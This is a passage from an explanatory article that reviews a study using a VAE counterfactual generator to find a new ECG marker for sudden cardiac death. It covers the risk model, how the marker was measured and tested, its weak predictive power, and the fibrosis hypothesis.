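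*Signal or noise?* cites a study in which clinicians found saliency maps for ECGs only slightly helpful, rating them 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. The clinicians who rated UniCoMTE's counterfactuals answered a different question, so the two ratings do not show which kind of explanation is better.

None of these studies measured whether people made better medical decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a study that came closer, which found that counterfactuals reduced clinicians' reliance on wrong AI outputs more than saliency maps did. However, it used tables of patient data, where a change such as lower blood pressure is easy to read. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for checking models.

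A trial for ECGs could randomly assign cardiologists to see a model's prediction alone, with a saliency map, or with a counterfactual. It would have to include many wrong predictions and count how often the cardiologists accepted them. A counterfactual that makes every prediction look like a textbook case could increase agreement with the model whether the model is right or wrong, and this would look like a success if the trial used only correct predictions.

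## Using counterfactuals to find a new ECG marker

Cardiologists could check the counterfactuals for atrial fibrillation and potassium because they already knew which signs to expect. Sudden cardiac death has no ECG sign reliable enough to guide treatment. A counterfactual for a model that predicts it might reveal a new sign, but nobody could tell from the counterfactual alone whether it was right. In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer and four colleagues published *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* in *Nature*. They used a generator to find what their risk model had learned, then tested the result on real patients.

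### The risk model

Many sudden cardiac deaths follow an arrhythmia in the ventricles, which an implanted defibrillator can stop. Doctors choose patients for these devices mainly by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. This is a poor guide, because most people who die suddenly never had their ejection fraction measured, and two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low ejection fraction never deliver a life-saving shock.

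Obermeyer and colleagues obtained all 441,614 ECGs recorded in the Swedish region of Halland between 2010 and 2016 and linked them to death certificates. They trained a 64-layer ResNet on ten-second recordings to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. Before any analysis, they put a random 40% of the patients in a "lockbox", which they opened only after *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. They then retrained the model on the other 60% and ran it once on the lockbox. Among patients under 80 without a defibrillator, the model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.872.

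Patients with the riskiest 2.2% of these ECGs had a 7.0% annual rate of sudden cardiac death, compared with 4.6% for patients with a low ejection fraction. The team chose the largest high-risk group whose rate, even at the lower end of its confidence interval, was above 4.9%, the median rate in the control groups of six earlier defibrillator trials. Only 13.9% of the high-risk group were known to have a low ejection fraction, so the model was mostly finding people whom the usual test had not flagged.

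Death certificates can list an arrhythmia as the cause when the person died of a stroke or lung failure, and a model trained on them could learn the same error. The model was therefore tested on a hospital registry in Taiwan, where staff had investigated the cause of each cardiac arrest. It separated people who later had an arrhythmic arrest from other emergency patients with an AUC of 0.767. For arrests with other causes, the AUC was 0.582, not far above chance.

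### Turning a low-risk beat into a high-risk one

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE) that works on single heartbeats rather than whole recordings. The procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the ten-second recordings into individual beats, each with all 12 leads.
2. Train a VAE with 512 latent numbers on these beats.
3. Train a second risk model, with the same design as the first, on single beats.
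4. Choose 56 beats at random, a number limited by the hours of computing that each one needs, and encode them.
5. Calculate how the predicted risk changes with each latent number, move the code a little way in the direction that raises the risk, and decode it into a new beat.
6. Repeat step 5 from the new code until the predicted risk reaches the 90th percentile or 2,000 repetitions have passed.

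Step 5 is essentially Goldwasser and Hooker's rule for photographs, with the predicted risk as the output to raise. The article's methods section mentions no penalty for moving far from the original beat, and the finer details are in a supplement and the published code.

The search that produced the pictures follows the single-beat model, while the AUC of 0.872 belongs to the ten-second model. The two models share a design and training procedure, but the main article does not report the single-beat model's accuracy. The search also stops at the 90th percentile, whereas the high-risk group begins near the 98th. Risk rises steeply between the two, so the finished beats may lack whatever distinguishes the patients at highest risk.

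A VAE can also lose a feature that the risk model uses. Two members of the team, Miller and Obermeyer, had worked on this problem before. In *Discriminative Regularization for Latent Variable Models with Applications to Electrocardiography* (2019), they and their colleagues warned that a generative model may fail to capture features that predict a heart attack but account for little of the variation between signals. They addressed this, as StylEx does, by including a predictive model in the generator's training. The methods section of the 2026 article does not mention this remedy.

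### Familiar changes and an unfamiliar one

As the predicted risk rose, the main direction of the heart's electrical activity rotated, and the waves grew taller in leads I and aVL and smaller in lead III. This pattern, called left axis deviation, often means that the left anterior fascicle, a branch of the left ventricle's electrical wiring, conducts poorly. In the chest leads, the activity turned towards the back. Cardiologists already associate both changes with narrowed coronary arteries, so Obermeyer and colleagues found them interesting but not surprising.

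The unfamiliar change was at the end of the QRS complex in lead aVL. In the low-risk beat, the voltage fell steeply from the R peak, dipped below the baseline in a sharp S wave and rose again. In the high-risk version, the S wave was missing and the descent ended in a slur. A saliency map for the same ECG marked this region as important but did not show that the problem was a missing S wave.

The team saw the same changes when they compared real low-risk and high-risk beats. The changes were harder to see when they directly compared people who died suddenly with everyone else, probably because sudden death followed only 0.6% of the ECGs within a year and many survivors also had high-risk hearts. Using the model's predictions, the team could compare much larger groups that differed more clearly in risk.

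A slur in a VAE's output could be an artifact, because the blur typical of VAEs would also remove a sharp S wave. The comparison of real beats makes this less likely, but a visual impression of typical beats is weak evidence, so the team needed a measurement that worked without the VAE.

### From a picture to a number

They took the stretch from the R peak to the end of the QRS complex in lead aVL and calculated two averages. If the voltages in this stretch are v₀, v₁, …, vₙ, these are, give or take a sample at the ends,

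D₁ = (1/n) Σ |vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ|

D₂ = (1/n) Σ |vᵢ₊₂ − 2vᵢ₊₁ + vᵢ|

D₁ is the average change in voltage from one sample to the next, so it measures steepness. D₂ is the average change in slope, so it measures how sharply the line bends. A slurred ending should lower both.

Suppose the stretch lasts 40 ms, which is 20 steps at the study's sampling rate of 500 Hz. In a sharp beat, the voltage falls from 1.0 mV to −0.3 mV and returns to zero. These changes total 1.6 mV, so D₁ is 0.08 mV per step. In a slurred beat, the voltage falls from 1.0 mV to zero and stays there, so D₁ is 0.05 mV per step.

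A beat with low voltages can get the same score as a slurred one. If every voltage in the sharp beat were 40% lower, D₁ would be 0.048, although the S wave would be just as sharp. Low voltage cannot explain the altered beats, because their waves in aVL grew taller. But it could matter when the formula is applied to thousands of patients, some of whom have low voltages for other reasons.

### Testing the marker on real patients

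The team then used regression to test whether D₁ and D₂ predicted outcomes in real patients. In Sweden the outcome was sudden cardiac death. In the United States, where the researchers had no death certificates, it was a diagnosis of a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia in the year after the ECG. According to the article, lower values were associated with significantly higher risk in both countries, with and without adjustment for standard ECG measurements. In Taiwan the association was about as large but not significant. The Taiwanese data included only 257 cardiac arrests, 96 of them arrhythmic, which was probably too few to tell whether the association holds there.

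The American result is the more independent of the two positive ones because its 251,858 ECGs came from another health system and another manufacturer's equipment. The team produced all its generative-model results using the first 60% of the Swedish data, not the lockbox, because the process was slow and involved several rounds of human review.

The *Peer Review File* published with the *Nature* article gives more detail on the Swedish test, but its figures come from the version the referees read, in which the full model had an AUC of 0.84. After adjustment for heart rate, the usual intervals and the electrical axis, a D₁ in aVL that was one standard deviation lower was associated with 0.10 percentage points more sudden deaths per year, about a fifth of the average rate of 0.52%. Left axis deviation was associated with a slightly smaller increase, of 0.08 points. D₂ in aVL did not significantly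 predict sudden death in this analysis, though it did predict ventricular arrhythmias. The listed adjustments do not include the height of the R wave, so low voltage could explain part of the association.

One referee was surprised that a change in a single lead could matter so much, and asked how well other leads would do. The team calculated D₁ and D₂ in every lead and trained a separate network on each lead's full waveform. The last column of the table gives the annual rate of sudden death among the 1.8% of ECGs that each predictor ranked riskiest.

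| Predictor | AUC | Sudden deaths in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ in lead aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| D₂ in lead aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| D₁ in lead III | 0.61 | 1.4% |
| D₂ in lead III | 0.63 | 1.2% |
| D₂ in lead V5 | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| Network trained on lead aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Full 12-lead model | 0.84 | 6.1% |

An AUC of 0.58 means that if we pick one ECG that preceded a sudden death and one that did not, the marker ranks them correctly 58% of the time. The full model does so 84% of the time. The marker is therefore real but weak, and most of the model's predictive power comes from other information. The team replied that they had highlighted the marker as a source of hypotheses, not for its predictive power.

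The marker is also not unique to aVL. The team wrote that the change had consistently looked most striking there over several runs, but that most leads did about as well numerically, contrary to their expectations. The lead equations explain part of this. At every instant, aVL equals half the result of subtracting lead III from lead I, so a slur in aVL has to come from one or both of those leads.

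The results for D₂ are harder to explain. In leads II, V3 and aVR, sharper bends were associated with more sudden deaths, not fewer. Electrical noise may partly explain this, since rapid jitter raises D₂ more than D₁ and sick patients may produce noisier recordings. Either way, a smoother QRS complex does not mean higher risk in every lead.

### What the counterfactual contributed

The team used the counterfactual to decide where to look for a marker, but the evidence that the marker predicts death came from real recordings. Once defined, D₁ can be calculated without the VAE or the risk model. It also predicted arrhythmias in San Diego, which it should not have done if the slur had been only blur.

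Obermeyer's co-author Sendhil Mullainathan had earlier set out this division of labour for the social sciences. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) point out that researchers have formal rules for testing hypotheses but mostly come up with them informally. Their example is an algorithm that predicts from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge will order jail. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, researchers using the method show people paired examples and ask them to name the difference. A feature that people consistently name becomes a hypothesis to investigate.

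The ECG article describes human review of the waveforms, but it does not report whether independent cardiologists picked out the slur when shown the same pairs of beats. That check would have been useful because people who have studied one lead for months may see more in it than others do. The numbers for the other leads suggest that something like this happened.

The regressions also leave open whether the risk model uses the slur. They show that D₁ is associated with death, but a model may not use every feature that predicts its target. The team could test this by restoring the S wave in a high-risk beat, adjusting the other limb leads to match, and measuring how far the predicted risk falls. The article reports no such test, though the saliency map is some evidence that the model responds to this part of the beat.

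### The fibrosis hypothesis

A marker is more useful if somebody can explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the slur reflects fibrosis, a buildup of collagen between heart muscle cells. Collagen does not conduct electricity. They imagine a uniform sheet of muscle with small obstacles scattered at random. A wave of activation crossing the sheet would split around each obstacle and become more disordered as it went, so the effect would be greatest at the end of the QRS complex. The thin left anterior fascicle would also be easy to damage, which could explain the left axis deviation.

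The team has not yet run this thought experiment in a computer model of the heart. For physical evidence, they used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, which a small number of patients had in their records. Reviewers who did not know the patients' predicted risk found faint, diffuse enhancement more often in the highest-risk tenth of patients. This enhancement means that a contrast agent had collected throughout the ventricle, which usually indicates fibrosis.

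The scans are suggestive at best. They cover only patients whose doctors had ordered an MRI, who are unlikely to be typical. MRI also often misses diffuse fibrosis, which only a biopsy can confirm. Most importantly, the comparison was between patients with high and low predicted risk, not between patients with and without the slur, so fibrosis could raise the model's prediction through another ECG feature. Comparing D₁ with biopsy results in the same patients would be a more direct test.

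The team also takes the similar results across leads as a sign of a process that affects the whole heart muscle. That may be right, but the leads overlap so much that even a local fault would show up in several of them.

### What a single beat cannot show

The ten-second model could have learned from the rhythm as well as the shape of the beats. Irregular intervals, pauses and extra beats from the ventricles might all help to predict a fatal arrhythmia. The team reasonably chose single beats because they make changes in shape easier to see, but this meant the search could only find a marker of shape.

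Comparing the two risk models on the same patients would roughly show what was lost. If the single-beat model were nearly as accurate, rhythm would add little. Patlatzoglou and colleagues found a modest loss for five-year mortality when they reduced recordings to one beat, but sudden death from arrhythmia may depend more on rhythm than overall mortality does. Researchers could run the same kind of search on ten-second ECGs with a generator of whole recordings, such as CoFE's. They could then turn any change in rhythm into a number, such as the variability of the RR intervals, and test it in the same way.

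### Reactions to the study

Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the paper and wrote a commentary on it for *Nature*, said in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* that the study had extracted new knowledge from an AI model, even though generations of cardiologists had already examined ECGs. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and was not involved in the study, called the research important but said much more was needed before doctors could use it to choose patients for defibrillators.

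Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator just because the model rates their ECG as high risk. In the Swedish data, high-risk patients with a defibrillator died suddenly 54.4% less often than the team's regression predicted. But doctors had selected these patients to receive the device, so only a randomized trial can show whether it would save others. For now, Obermeyer suggests using the model to decide who should have further tests.

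A second referee was disappointed that the team had not released the model's weights. The researchers replied that they were unsure how European privacy law would apply and hoped to reconsider after publication. Outside groups therefore cannot yet repeat the search on the original model, but they can calculate D₁ and D₂ on any digital ECG, including the freely available Taiwanese recordings.
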